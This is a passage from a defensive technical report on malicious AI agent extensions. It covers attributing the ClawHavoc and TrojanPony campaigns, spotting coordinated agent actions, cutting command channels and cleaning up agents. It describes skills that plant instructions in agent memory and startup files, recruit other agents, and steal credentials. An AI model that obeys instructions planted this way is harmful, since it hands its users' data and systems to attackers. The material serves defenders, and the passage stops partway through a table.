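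Finding the same malware in two extensions is weaker evidence of a single operator, because criminals can buy it. Koi reports that Atomic Stealer costs $500 to $1,000 a month on Telegram. Different malware names also do not prove that two cases are separate. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) describes a program from ClawHavoc's server as probably a new strain of NovaStealer, while Koi identified programs from that server as Atomic Stealer.

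If one malicious extension installs another, they probably have the same author. *OSS Malicious Package Analysis in the Wild* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) drew this conclusion about software packages, but found such links among only 28 of the 23,425 malicious packages it collected. It also linked packages that appeared in the same security report, which is weaker evidence of a shared author because one report may describe several attackers.

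### Reused text, accounts, dates and names

Skill authors often copy one another. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 137,470 skills and found that 66.8% had at least one near copy. In 95.3% of the matching pairs, the two skills had different authors. The paper also identified 22 skills, published from three accounts, that ran ClawHavoc's malware. The skills most similar to these had similarity scores of 0.94 to 0.96 out of 1, but almost all of them lacked the malicious command. Grouping skills by overall similarity would therefore have implicated many innocent authors.

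Following such links from one skill to the next makes the problem worse, because if A resembles B and B resembles C, a program may group all three even if A and C have little in common. The largest group that Zhu and colleagues built this way contained 61,651 skills, 45% of the total.

Automatically generated templates can also create false links. *SkillCenter* (2026) describes two skills that were based on unrelated research papers but had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.85 because they shared a template. Jaccard similarity is the number of text fragments found in both documents divided by the number found in either.

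Shared text is strong evidence that extensions have the same operator when it is unusual and is the harmful part of each extension. Common attack code is not strong evidence, because anyone could have copied it. For example, Guo and colleagues found that the reverse shell in a calculator skill worked exactly like one in a malicious PyPI package, with only the server address changed.

Two extensions from the same account usually have the same operator, unless somebody has stolen the account. An unusually large number of uploads is also a warning sign, although some accounts simply collect and republish other people's skills. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, the median publisher had one skill, only 19 of 2,392 publishers had more than twenty, and the largest had 266. New accounts are easy to create. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), publishing on ClawHub required only a SKILL.md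 file and an account more than a week old, so nobody could have distinguished the ClawHavoc accounts from legitimate newcomers in advance.

OpenSourceMalware connected two of those accounts because one had starred the other's projects and published skills that downloaded files from the other's GitHub account. The downloads are the better evidence, because one account was distributing files that the other controlled. Stars are weaker evidence because anyone can give one, although they are unusual. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that 77.86% of skills had neither stars nor comments. The history of ClawHub's code repository does not help link accounts, because the registry's own bot made all the entries.

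Upload times alone are weak evidence that extensions share an operator. Guo and colleagues report that submissions to major registries rose from under 50 to over 500 a day within weeks. At 500 a day, about 21 skills arrive every hour, and most are presumably unrelated.

Names are more useful for linking extensions to one operator if they follow an unusual pattern, such as the 28 "auto-updater" skills with random endings that one account published. A common topic such as cryptocurrency is weak evidence of a link. *Tracking What Works* (2026), a study of password-stealing malware, groups infections by the product the malware imitated and then by version number, so fake copies of Photoshop, for example, could form three separate campaigns. It calls a software campaign actionable only if it includes at least one valid web address, and otherwise labels it "worth watching."

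A similar rule would suit extensions. Two extensions belong in the same group if they share a live attack server or an unusual harmful passage, and at least one other link supports the match. Each new member should match a confirmed malicious extension directly, not through a chain of copies. Weaker matches are a reason for someone to read the files, but not enough to group the extensions.

### ClawHavoc and its overlapping counts

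In its first count, from February 2026, Koi found 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 of them to ClawHavoc because their tactics were nearly identical. These skills required a fake helper program, which came from a password-protected archive on Windows and through a paste site on Macs.

The other six skills show that a campaign's size depends on which links the investigator accepts. Koi listed three of them as a separate campaign because they required a fake program called AuthTool. But their command for Mac users contacted the same server as ClawHavoc's, so grouping by server would raise ClawHavoc's total to 338. The other three were better-polymarket, a second skill with a similar backdoor, and rankaj. They used different addresses, but Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc* (2026), a report from a Chinese security company, discusses the last two as part of the same incident.

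Koi's later count of 824, from 16 February, covers all the malicious skills it had found on ClawHub. Koi reports that the ClawHavoc campaign had expanded but does not say how many of the 824 skills belonged to it, so these counts do not show that the campaign grew from 335 skills to 824.

Another security company, Acronis, counted 575 malicious skills from 13 accounts, according to Cyber Security News' *Hackers Leveraged Hugging Face and ClawHub With 575+ Malicious Skills*. SecurityWeek's *Hugging Face, ClawHub Abused for Malware Distribution* reports that two accounts, hightower6eu and sakaen736jih, published 334 and 199 of these skills, together 93% of the total. Both accounts also published the most malicious skills in Antiy CERT's count.

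| Counted by | Date of count | What it covers | Total | From hightower6eu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 2 February 2026 | One account | 314 | 314 |
| OpenSourceMalware | 3 February 2026 | Seven accounts | 386 | 354 |
| Antiy CERT | 5 February 2026 | Twelve accounts, including deleted skills | 1,184 | 677 |
| Acronis | Not given | Thirteen accounts | 575 | 334 |

The last column adds up to 1,679 skills from hightower6eu, but no single source found more than 677. Acronis and Antiy CERT also both counted skills from the second account, finding 199 and 390 respectively. All 533 skills that Acronis attributed to the two accounts could be among the 1,067 that Antiy CERT found.

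The counts differ partly because hightower6eu was still uploading skills when VirusTotal published its count. Antiy CERT also searched the registry's history, which includes deleted skills. Standards differed too, and OpenSourceMalware's total appears to include at least one skill that it marked as harmless. Automated verdicts are no more consistent. Xiong and Zhang found that ClawHub's three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 skills (38%).

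Alongside Koi's 341 skills, Unit 42 lists an estimate by the security company Bitdefender that about 17% of early OpenClaw skills carried malicious payloads. These figures overlap because both describe the same early wave. If Antiy CERT's labels are correct, the accounts published at least 1,184 distinct malicious skills. Finding the exact number would require merging the lists and removing duplicates by publisher, name and file hash.

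The number of people behind the accounts is also uncertain. Koi believes it found a single campaign, Cyber Security News describes the two largest accounts as two threat actors, and Antiy CERT writes that the relationships need further analysis. The shared server makes some coordination likely, but partners or paying customers could also share one. A defender can block the server without knowing which explanation is right.

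A few large campaigns can also distort research. Two accounts published 81% of the 703 real malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected, and one actor was behind 54.1% of the cases that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed. A detector could score well on such data by detecting one campaign, so researchers should report how many campaigns it detects as well as how many skills.

### What to compare across machines

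An operator can also be exposed by agents on different machines doing the same thing at about the same time. An organization can look for this by comparing three kinds of event:

- First contact: a machine connects to an address that it has never contacted before.
- Configuration change: something edits the agent's startup files, permissions, hooks or scheduled jobs.
- Rare or destructive action: an agent does something that agents in the organization seldom do, such as deleting a backup, exporting stored passwords or sending money.

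Each record needs to include the time, the agent and the extensions that agent had loaded. The machines' clocks also have to agree, since an error of a few minutes could hide a burst of activity.

The content of an event sometimes matters more than its timing. If the same new line appears in the memory files of 12 agents within a week, it deserves investigation even if no two of the files changed on the same day. Similarly, letssendit's operator waited for enough agents to join, so the agents' payments could have been days apart, but they all went to the same wallet.

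### How unlikely simultaneous actions are

Suppose an organization has 200 agents, and each takes a rare action once in ten days on average. Together they take it 20 times a day, or about 0.07 times in five minutes. If the agents act independently and are equally likely to act at any time, the number of actions in five minutes follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly k actions is e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!, where λ is the average number.

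For λ = 0.0694, the probabilities for five or more actions add up to about 0.000000013, or 1 in 80 million. A year contains 105,120 five-minute periods, so the organization can convert each probability into an expected number of false alarms:

| Actions that trigger an alert | Chance in one five-minute period | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 1 in 434 | 242 |
| 3 or more | 1 in 18,900 | 5.6 |
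| 4 or more | 1 in 1.1 million | 0.1 |
| 5 or more | 1 in 80 million | 0.0013, or one in about 750 years |

Fixed periods can miss a burst that crosses a boundary, such as three actions at 10:04 and two at 10:06. The organization can avoid this by checking the five minutes after every action, but more coincidences would then trigger false alarms. With a threshold of five, this method would produce about one false alarm in 150 years. An organization that monitored 100 kinds of equally rare action would get one about every 18 months.

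A five-minute period suits an order that reaches all agents at once, but agents that check in every 30 minutes, like ClawSwarm's, would spread their actions over half an hour. With 30-minute periods, the average rises to 0.42 actions per period, and five or more would fall in the same period by chance about 1.3 times a year. Raising the threshold to six would reduce this to about once in 11 years.

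### Why harmless agents act together

In practice, agents' activity is correlated and varies by hour. If people use the 200 agents only during a 40-hour working week, the same number of actions falls into less than a quarter of the time, which raises the average to 0.29 actions per five working minutes. Five or more actions would then occur in a five-minute window by chance about once every three years, instead of once every 750 years.

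A shared update has a much larger effect. Suppose a new version of the agent's software changes a configuration file on 60 of the 200 machines in one hour. That averages five changes per five-minute period, so a threshold of five would set off about seven alerts in that hour. A job scheduled for nine o'clock on every machine could set off an alert each morning.

Outages can also make agents act together. When a model provider's service fails, many agents may switch to a backup provider at once. Each changes its settings and contacts a new address, which matches two of the three warning signs.

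The figure of 1 in 80 million therefore means only that independent agents would almost never act together like this. Agents that do so probably have a common cause, but that cause will often be harmless, so the figure is not the probability that an alert is false. To choose a realistic threshold, an organization can apply the test to its own records from the past 90 days and count the alerts it would have received. It can also compare alerts with a list of updates, scheduled jobs and outages, but it should not automatically ignore alerts during an update, because a malicious extension can arrive through one.

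The next step is to look for something the agents share. Suppose five agents acted together, and all five have an extension that only 20 of the 200 agents have. If the extension had nothing to do with the event, the probability of this match would be (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196), or about 1 in 164,000. The match strongly suggests the extension is involved, but a harmless update to it would produce the same pattern, so an investigator still has to find out what made the agents act.

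### What a single organization cannot see

Suppose an operator controls 5,000 agents, two in each of 2,500 companies. When they all act at once, each company sees only two actions. In the example with 200 agents, a company that investigated every pair of simultaneous actions would have about 242 false alarms a year, so it would probably set a higher threshold and miss the attack.

A registry's operator can see every listing, account and upload time, so it can search for a shared address and ban a whole group of accounts. OpenClaw banned the accounts behind the five skills that Unit 42 reported. But incomplete removals can leave many victims exposed. On 5 February, Antiy CERT found 60 packages from one ClawHavoc account still online, with 14,285 downloads in total. The operator also can't normally see what agents do after an extension is installed.

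Model providers see some extension activity, because agents send them a skill's instructions along with the user's request. A provider could notice the same harmful passage in many customers' sessions, or many agents attempting the same rare action at once. OpenAI had a similarly broad view in the SesameOp case. But each provider sees only its own customers, and its privacy commitments may limit what it can search.

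Shared threat reports can combine these partial views. Zhou and colleagues found little overlap between different sources' lists of malicious packages, so an organization that relied on one list would have missed many known cases. They had only a name and version for more than 60% of the packages, which they attribute to registry administrators removing the files. Anyone who reports a malicious extension should therefore save a copy and its hash first.

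A good report also includes the addresses, the harmful passage, the publisher and the upload times, and explains how the investigator verified each link. Other organizations can then search their own records and decide whether the cases are related.

Automatic sharing works better for programs than for written instructions. In June 2026, VirusTotal described a plug-in for OpenClaw and another agent, Hermes, that automatically submits compiled programs for others to analyze, but never scripts, documentation or other text. This protects users' private files, but if a skill's harmful part is in its written instructions, somebody would have to report it.

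## Cutting off the command channel

Once defenders know which server, domain or account an attacker uses to send commands, they can cut the connection on one machine, across an organization or for every victim at once. The wider measures protect more people but depend on outsiders, who may act slowly or not at all. The speeds below are rough estimates because there appear to be no measurements for agent extensions.

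| Measure | Who can do it | How fast it works | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the machine | Its owner or IT staff | Minutes | All work that needs the network |
| Block an address | Network staff | Minutes | Anything else at that address |
| Permit only listed addresses | Network staff | Minutes, after weeks of preparation | Every useful service missing from the list |
| Redirect a domain | Network staff locally; the domain's registrar for everyone | Minutes locally, days or more globally | Any honest content on the domain |
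| Close an account or revoke a key | The service that issued it | Minutes once the service decides to act | Any honest use of the same account |
| Take down a server or domain | The hosting company or registrar, sometimes under a court order | Hours to months, or never | Other customers' sites on a shared server |

### How the local measures work

The fastest way to cut off the command channel completely is to disconnect the whole machine from the network. Closing the agent is not enough, because it does not stop programs that the extension started separately, such as the detached shell that better-polymarket opened. For an agent that runs in the cloud, the equivalent is to disconnect its container or virtual machine.

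Network staff can have the firewall refuse connections to an address, or have the organization's DNS resolver, which turns domain names into numeric addresses, refuse to look up a name. Either rule takes minutes to add, but the operator can get around it by moving to a new address or name.

An egress allow-list can block an operator's server even if defenders don't know its address. Defenders usually build the list by recording what the agents contact for a few weeks and keeping the destinations the agents need. If a malicious extension is already running, its server will be in that record, so someone has to check each entry before permitting it.

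Sinkholing redirects a malicious domain to a server that defenders run. Infected machines then send their beacons to the defenders, who learn which machines are infected. An organization can do this for its own machines through its DNS resolver. Redirecting the domain for everyone requires a court order or the cooperation of the registrar (the company that sold the name). Sinkholing does not work when the malware contacts an IP address directly, as omnicogg and the tampered Cursor add-on did. For agents, the sinkhole should also return an empty reply, since an agent that expects instructions may act on any text it receives.

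### Whether to watch first

Watching a live command channel can reveal other infected machines, the operator's aims and any backup servers, but it also gives the operator more time to do harm. Watching an agent in the ClawSwarm network for a day would give the server's operators 48 opportunities to send a harmful order.

Defenders can sometimes monitor a command channel without leaving a victim connected to it. *SynkLoader*, from the security company Expel, describes conventional malware that sent encrypted pings to its server and ran whatever Python code came back. Expel's analysts wrote a script that imitated the pings but stored the code instead of running it. The first module they captured gathered details about the victim's computer. The malware's operator may notice such a script, so it should run from a connection that does not identify the victim.

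An organization should cut the command channel at once if the agent can reach passwords, money, customer data or backups, or if a harmful command has already arrived. Leaving the channel open to watch it makes sense for a machine with nothing of value on it, but only for a fixed time. If several machines are infected, it is better to cut them all off at the same time, because cutting off one may warn the attacker.

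Cutting the channel abruptly can also cause damage. Shai-Hulud 2.0, the npm worm, carried code to destroy the user's files if its other functions failed. Pausing a virtual machine at the moment it is disconnected reduces this risk.

Some evidence disappears quickly, so if the machine is not in immediate danger, staff should save it before the cut, in roughly this order:

1. the contents of the machine's memory, its running programs and its open connections
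2. the agent's session log, including the server's replies
3. the extension's files with their hashes, the agent's memory and configuration files, and any scheduled jobs
4. the firewall and DNS logs, which many systems overwrite after a few days or weeks

For an agent extension, the server's replies are the most important evidence to save because they may be the only copy of the orders. If saving everything would take hours, staff can disconnect the machine from the network but leave it switched on, which preserves most of its memory.

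### TrojanPony and its 64 fallback names

Blocking a single address does little against the TrojanPony campaign. Its fake coding skills install a Windows program called MopsStealer, which collects tasks from a server and downloads further modules, including one that steals passwords. According to ThreatRoundup, MopsStealer also has 64 fallback names on DuckDNS, a dynamic-DNS service that gives a fixed name to a machine whose numeric address changes. The operator can point any of these names to a new server within minutes.

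If a defender blocks only the main server, the program still has 64 names to try and needs only one to work. Suppose a block-list has a 95% chance of containing each name, independently of the others. The chance that it contains all 64 is 0.95⁶⁴, or less than 4%. Even at 99% per name, the chance is only about 53%. In practice, an analyst who reverse-engineers the program can extract all the names at once, but a new version can include a new set.

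Public lists covered the campaign poorly. The *MopsStealer* entry in ThreatFox, a public database of attack indicators, lists nine indicators, the last from 26 October. ThreatRoundup's short list for defenders contains six network addresses and none of the 64 names. AIR reported that the newest server and at least one fallback name still worked on 26 November.

Removing the attacker's GitHub account did not remove the kit. IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), a Chinese news report, breaks down the 487 repositories that still carried it:

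| Kind of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Surviving copies of the malicious skills | 413 |
| Repositories linked to a fake PC version of the game GTA VI | 51 |
| Genuine developers' repositories that the attacker had hijacked | 20 |
| Fake AI desktop apps | 3 |

Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that one fake skill was still on skills.sh on 29 November, with an install command. On 7 December, *Over 3,500 GitHub Repositories Distribute Mops Stealer Through Fake Software Downloads* (Baskin, 2026) described a much larger set of repositories that spread the same malware. Deleting repositories prevents new infections, but infected machines can still reach the malware's operator.

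### A block-list and an allow-list on the same case

Defenders can block all 64 fallbacks with one rule against the whole dynamic-DNS service instead of listing each server, though this also cuts off anyone who uses the service to reach a computer at home. MopsStealer connects through ports 406 and 408, whereas web traffic normally uses ports 80 and 443. A firewall that permits only the two web ports would have stopped the known versions, whatever server name they used.

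An allow-list for a coding agent might contain the model provider, GitHub and two package registries. It would block TrojanPony's main server, every fallback name and any later replacement, even if defenders didn't know the malware existed.

| Route | Block the known servers | Also block the dynamic-DNS service | Permit only listed addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known main server | Closed | Closed | Closed |
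| Fallback name that points to a new server | Open | Closed | Closed |
| New server under an unrelated domain | Open | Open | Closed |
| Download of the kit from GitHub | Open | Open | Open |
| Build secrets sent to Telegram | Open | Open | Usually open |

The last route was an automated job that the attacker added to the 20 hijacked repositories to send access keys to a Telegram chat. Such jobs usually run on GitHub's machines, outside the reach of a company's firewall, so each repository's owner has to delete the job and replace the keys.

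The allow-list works only if it covers every program on the computer, because MopsStealer runs separately from the agent. The malware bypasses Windows' administrator approval prompt and weakens Microsoft's antivirus program, so it could probably change a firewall on the same computer. The organization should therefore enforce the list on separate equipment, and laptops outside the office should send their traffic through that equipment too.

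The allow-list causes little trouble for an agent that always uses the same few services. A research agent that has to open arbitrary websites can't work with a short list, so it should have no access to passwords or private files.

### The ClawHavoc server that stayed in use

Koi published its findings on ClawHavoc in early February 2026. More than three months later, the campaign's main server was still active and skills were still directing agents to it, according to Unit 42. The server's address was public, but that did not oblige the hosting company to act, and Unit 42 does not report whether anyone asked the company to shut the server down.

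The skill with the oversized README, omnicogg, still fetched its malware from the published address, so an organization that had blocked that address at its firewall in February would have stopped the download in May. But the two trading skills that appeared on 17 May used a new server, which a blocklist from February would not have included.

Blocking an entire hosting network sometimes works when attackers keep replacing their domains. *Disposable Domains, Durable Hosting* (Johnson, 2026) describes five months of attacks on customers of the security company Black Hills. The attackers used fake human-verification pages, not agent extensions. Twelve of their domains led to a single IP address, and they had registered at least one replacement domain before any customer reached it. All four kinds of attack that Johnson traced started with a page from the same hosting provider.

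The provider's network produced about 150 alerts and four confirmed infections. Johnson found no legitimate service that the monitored customers needed from it, so blocking it would have caused them almost no disruption. The provider had 24 blocks of 256 addresses, or 6,144 in total, five blocks more than when Johnson's team first listed them. A blocking rule should therefore use the network's registered number, which covers new blocks automatically. The same rule would cut off thousands of legitimate services if applied to a large cloud company. Blocking the provider's network also would not necessarily disconnect a machine that was already infected, because some of the attacks received commands through other addresses.

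Even a court-backed takedown may not last. Lake (2026), in *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity*, found a server in August with records of attacks by Moobot, a botnet that a court-authorized operation had disrupted in 2024. A takedown gives defenders time to clean infected machines, but operators who remain free can set up new servers.

### Channels on services that an organization needs

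Some operators use services that a company can't block without disrupting its own work. In the Operation Muck and Load campaign, the malware could find the location of its next component on Pastebin, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram, Google Docs or GitCode, according to SecurityWeek. The operator posted the same encrypted information on several of them, so closing one account would leave the others.

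Only the service can close the attacker's account for every victim, as OpenAI did in the SesameOp case. A useful report to the service includes the account name or key found in the extension, the times of contact and the file hashes. The defender should not use the key to log in to the attacker's account, because doing so may be illegal and could destroy evidence. CLOSEDQUORUM, which consults up to four model providers, would require a report to each of them.

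While waiting for an answer, the organization can limit its block to places where nobody needs the service. For example, it can block Instagram on build servers but leave it available to the marketing department. If the service is a model provider, the organization can send all requests through a gateway that accepts only the organization's own access keys. Its agents keep working, while an extension that uses the attacker's key gets an error.

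No company can close an account on a public blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries nobody can delete. VPNCentral's *109 fake GitHub repositories spread SmartLoader and StealC malware* reports that SmartLoader gets its server's current address from the Polygon blockchain, so the operator can change servers without altering the malware. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) counted more than 800 repositories that posed as agent skills or MCP servers and delivered SmartLoader. GachiLoader, which criminals spread through a fake OpenClaw skill, also uses Polygon, according to OffSeq's *GachiLoader adopts AI skill lure*.

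This design still has two weak points. First, most organizations can block the service the malware has to contact to read the blockchain, and an allow-list would block its connection to the server whose address it finds there. Second, the blockchain is public, so defenders who know which entry the malware reads can learn each new address when the operator posts it.

### What keeps working after the cut

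Cutting off the command channel stops a malicious extension only if the harmful part has to come from outside. Matsuoka notes that an isolated model cannot contact an operator, even if its developer trained it to. However, a dormant rule already in the agent's memory stays there even if someone deletes the email that would have activated it.

| What the extension relies on | What the cut stops | What can continue |
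|---|---|---|
| Tasks from a server, as in ClawSwarm | New tasks | Tasks the agent has already collected |
| A date written in its code | Nothing, unless the attack needs the network | Deletion or damage on that date |
| Lines in startup files, as with devinism | Nothing | The agent reads the lines at every start |
| A login key, as in the Cursor case | The attacker's tunnel | Login by any other route to the machine |
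| A stealer that runs once | Further uploads | Use of the passwords already stolen |

VirusTotal (2026) explains that the skill wake-up got new instructions from its server, but its appeal to agents to recruit others was in the skill itself. An agent cut off from that server could therefore keep recommending the skill wherever it could still post.

Cutting off the command channel often comes too late to stop a stealer. Trend Micro found that the version of Atomic Stealer spread through OpenClaw skills did not set itself to run again after a restart, and that it stole Apple and KeePass password stores and the user's documents. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes servers that start a stealer before the agent first uses one of their tools. They also start a program that tampers with the clipboard. If such a program replaces a copied wallet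 address with one built into its code, it needs no connection to its operator.

Outbound logs can help show whether data left before the channel was cut. For the cloned Paperclip skills, Zenity Labs advises searching for three web addresses, especially for requests that sent data to one of them. If the malicious program ran, Zenity Labs treats both the agent and its machine as compromised, even if the channel is closed. Cutting the channel therefore gives defenders time to remove the extension and replace the passwords.

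### Checking that the channel is cut

Blocked connection attempts are better evidence that a cut worked than a network log with no traffic, because they show that the extension is still trying to connect and that the rule is stopping it. A lack of traffic does not prove that the cut worked, since the laptop may be off or the extension may have switched to an address that nobody is watching.

Staff should first test the rule from the affected machine, or from one with the same settings. They can add a harmless server of their own to the block-list and try to reach it from the agent, a command line and a separate program. They should repeat the test on a home network and a phone's hotspot, since an office firewall may not cover either. If the rule is an allow-list, they can test with any server that isn't on it.

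Defenders should then look for replacement channels. Any address that the machine first contacts after the cut deserves attention, particularly if several affected machines start contacting it. Defenders should examine DNS traffic as well as web traffic. *TrickBot Ditches HTTP for DNS Tunneling in Latest Variant* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on malware that hides its messages in DNS queries. The malware puts data into the name it looks up, and the organization's own resolver forwards the query to the operator's server. The machine never connects to that server directly, so a firewall rule against the server's address may not stop the exchange. DNS logs can reveal it as a stream of long, constantly changing names under one domain.

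The checks have to last longer than the extension's longest waiting time. Because wake-up made contact every four hours, an hour without contact does not show that its channel is cut off. If malware with 64 fallback names tried a new one every ten minutes, it would need 10 hours and 40 minutes to try them all. After saving the evidence, staff should also restart the machine and watch again, because MopsStealer has four scheduled tasks that can relaunch it.

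After an account is closed or a key is revoked, the service should confirm that it now refuses requests made with that account or key. Some services let existing sessions continue until they expire, so staff should also ask the provider to end those sessions.

Staff can also compare the machines that contact the sinkhole with the inventory of machines that have the extension. If the inventory lists 12 machines and only 9 contact the sinkhole, the other 3 may be switched off or may be reaching the operator by another route. Staff should find and isolate those 3 before treating the channel as cut.

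## Removing the extension and restoring the agent

Cutting the command channel leaves the extension and its changes on the machine. If the registry removes the extension, nobody new can install it from there, but existing users usually keep their copies.

### Why installed copies survive a registry's removal

Installing a skill puts a copy of its folder on the user's machine. After Zenity's report on the cloned Paperclip skills, Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, deleted the listings and repositories. But Zenity Labs warned that copies of the instructions might remain on users' machines, in other repositories and on sites that collect skills. According to TechRadar, users had to delete their own copies by hand.

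With the repository gone, an agent using one of those copies could no longer fetch the fake Paperclip from GitHub, but it could still download the password-stealing program as long as the attacker's server worked.

### Registries that can disable installed copies

Microsoft can uninstall a malicious extension from users' copies of Visual Studio Code and block new installations. From the start of 2025 to June, it reviewed 136 extensions for malicious code and removed 110, according to Microsoft's *Security and Trust in Visual Studio Marketplace* (2025).

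OpenClaw's published enforcement measures for ClawHub include hiding, quarantining or revoking a listing, blocking downloads, and banning publishers. None of these affects a copy that somebody has already installed.

Claude Code users uninstall plugins by running a command themselves, according to Anthropic's *Discover and install prebuilt plugins through marketplaces*. Plugins from Anthropic's own marketplaces update automatically by default, but those from other marketplaces do not, so users may not receive a publisher's fix. Removing a marketplace from a machine also uninstalls its plugins, which is a quick way to remove an untrustworthy publisher's plugins. Anthropic says administrators can require a marketplace on every machine, so they should lift any such requirement before removing the marketplace.

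Remote uninstallation can also do damage. In February 2025, Microsoft wrongly judged a VS Code color theme to be malicious and removed it from millions of users' machines. The theme had nearly 4 million installs, according to SC Media's *Microsoft restores VS Code theme flagged as malicious*. Microsoft also banned the developer, whose extensions had more than 13 million installs in total. The developer blamed an outdated component and complained that nobody had asked about it before the ban. Two weeks later, Microsoft restored the theme and apologized.

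Human review did not prevent this mistake, because Microsoft's investigators had reached the wrong conclusion. Losing a color theme is a nuisance, but wrongly removing an extension that handles a company's orders could stop the company's work. Remote removal may also delete the extension's files before an investigator copies them, and it can make users think the machine is clean when the extension has left something behind.

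### What uninstalling leaves behind

Extensions can leave several kinds of changes outside their own folders:

| What remains | Documented example | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled job | Early ClawHub skills that posed as automatic updaters | The computer's job scheduler |
| Running program | The command-line connection that better-polymarket opened | The list of running programs |
| Startup instructions | Lines that devinism added to SOUL.md and AGENTS.md | Every text file the agent loads at startup |
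| Recurring task | The HEARTBEAT.md file that wake-up installed | The agent's own task files |
| Changed configuration | Startup hooks from an attack on npm packages | Agent and editor settings in every project |
| Login key | The key that evilweather added | The accepted keys of every account, including the administrator's |
| Copied credentials | Keys stolen through the cloned Paperclip skills | The services that issued them |
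| Instructions passed on | The recruiting appeals in wake-up | Shared memory, messages and other agents |

The automatic updaters that Unit 42 described show why the order of cleaning matters. Someone who deleted the skill's folder and then searched for skills would have found nothing, even though a scheduled job still kept the machine under outside control.

Matsuoka reports that Mini Shai-Hulud, the May 2026 attack that added a hook to Claude Code's settings, also added a task that Visual Studio Code runs when the user opens a folder. The malware then searched the disk for other code repositories and copied both changes into them. A team that cleaned only the first project could therefore restart the malware by opening another. According to Anthropic, the hook runs when a session begins or resumes, so reopening an old conversation also restarts the malware.

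Shared project settings can bring back an ordinary plugin too. Claude Code lets a user install a plugin for everyone who works on a repository and records that choice in the repository's settings file. If someone uninstalls the plugin only from their own account, the file may still list it for their colleagues.

A user could also miss the login key from evilweather by checking only their own list of keys. VirusTotal found that the skill added the key to the list for root, the administrator account, which agents in containers often use.

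Lines planted in MEMORY.md can also remain after the skill is removed, according to *Weaponizing autonomy* (2026) by ThreatDown, which sells security software. Restarting the agent does not remove such lines. In the *AgentWorm* experiments, the planted instructions remained after five restarts in all 90 trials that tested this.

### Deciding which credentials are lost

Uninstalling an extension does not undo the theft of a password. The cloned Paperclip skills downloaded a program that checked 127 places for credentials on Macs and Linux machines, and 108 on Windows. Its targets included login keys, cloud accounts, package registries, databases and the settings of AI coding tools.

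Zenity Labs advises investigating the installation and replacing every credential the program could have accessed unless the owner can rule out that it ran.

Ruling that out is difficult because the attacker's code deleted the downloaded program afterwards. One version left a small file named .tsbuildinfo in the folder where it ran. Ordinary programming tools create files with the same name, but the attacker's file contained only a timestamp. Finding it shows that the download code started, but not that the theft succeeded. Not finding it proves little, since other versions started in other ways.

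The program's upload included a list of every file it had read. An organization that records its decrypted traffic could use that list to see what the attacker received. Without that list, it is safest to assume the attacker has everything in the places the program checked.

### The recovery order

Each step protects the ones after it:

1. Isolate the affected machines and agents. Staff also switch off synchronization and automatic forwarding, make shared storage read-only and cancel the agents' credentials.
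2. Save evidence, including copies of the memory and configuration files with their hashes. Later steps will change or delete these files.
3. Stop the agent and end all its sessions. A running agent still has the planted instructions in its current conversation, and could write them back into a file that somebody has just cleaned.
4. Remove the extension and everything that could restart it, such as jobs, hooks, login keys and startup lines.
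5. Rebuild the agent's memory from records of known origin.
6. Create new credentials from a clean device. If someone creates them on an infected machine, the malware can steal them too.
7. Restore the user's files and reinstall approved extensions from copies with recorded hashes.
8. Watch the agent while returning its permissions gradually.

Credentials appear twice because canceling old ones and issuing new ones serve different purposes. Matsuoka recommends canceling the old ones at the start, since that removes the agent's power to act even if nobody knows where the harmful instruction is. Staff should issue new ones only once the agent is clean. They should also look for keys or accounts the attacker created with the stolen credentials, because canceling the originals may not disable these.

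If malware ran with administrator rights, step 4 should be to completely reinstall the machine. Nobody can list every change the malware might have made, and it may have altered the tools staff would use to find them.

### What each kind of stored state needs

Matsuoka matches each place where a harmful rule can survive with a way to reset it:

| What may contain the rule | Reset | What this involves |
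|---|---|---|
| The model, or adapters that modify it | Replace | Use a copy with a known hash, and withdraw models derived from the bad one |
| Templates and loading code supplied with the model | Reinstall | Replace these as well as the model itself |
| Memory, search indexes and saved experience | Rebuild | Set the old store aside and reconstruct it from records of known origin |
| Startup instructions and identity files | Restore | Copy signed versions from a place the agent cannot change |
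| Skills, plugins, hooks and packages | Rebuild | Uninstall them, rebuild the environment they ran in and replace every credential they could reach |
| Emails, documents and web pages in the current session | Clear | End the session and quarantine the item before anyone reopens it |
| Permissions, credentials and the systems they control | Revoke | Cancel and reissue access, and check that those systems are intact |

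A malicious skill rarely changes the model itself, especially if another company hosts the model. Replacing the model would then take effort without removing the harmful rule from the agent's memory.

Owners can restore startup files directly from a backup because the files are short and owners know what they should contain. Memory is harder to restore because it changes every day. A backup made after the extension was installed may contain the planted instruction, while an older one lacks the useful things the agent has learned since.

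The backup should be from before the extension was installed, not just before it turned malicious. A backup from 10 July, the day before the cloned Paperclip skills turned malicious, could still contain code that the attacker had already added elsewhere in their repository.

Staff can then add newer memories one at a time, using the record of who or what wrote each one, when, and from which source. They can restore a memory after a check if a user typed it or if it matches a company document. They should leave out anything the agent wrote after reading an unknown web page unless somebody can confirm it. If the memory is a plain text file without these details, a person has to read every line or let the agent start with an empty file.

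### An invented case of 50 agents

In an invented example, a company has 50 agents, and its inventory shows a malicious skill on 6 of them. The skill has planted a line in the private memory of each of these agents, instructing the agent to reinstall the skill and copy the line into every other memory it can write to.

Four of the six agents use only their private memories. Of the other two, one also writes to the shared sales memory and the other to the shared support memory. Eight other agents use the sales memory and five use the support memory, including one that uses both. That adds 12 agents to the cleaning list.

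One of the 12, which belongs to the sales group, also writes to a planning memory that four more agents use. The list now looks like this:

| Stage of the search | Agents on the list | Private memories | Shared memories | Memories to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with the skill | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
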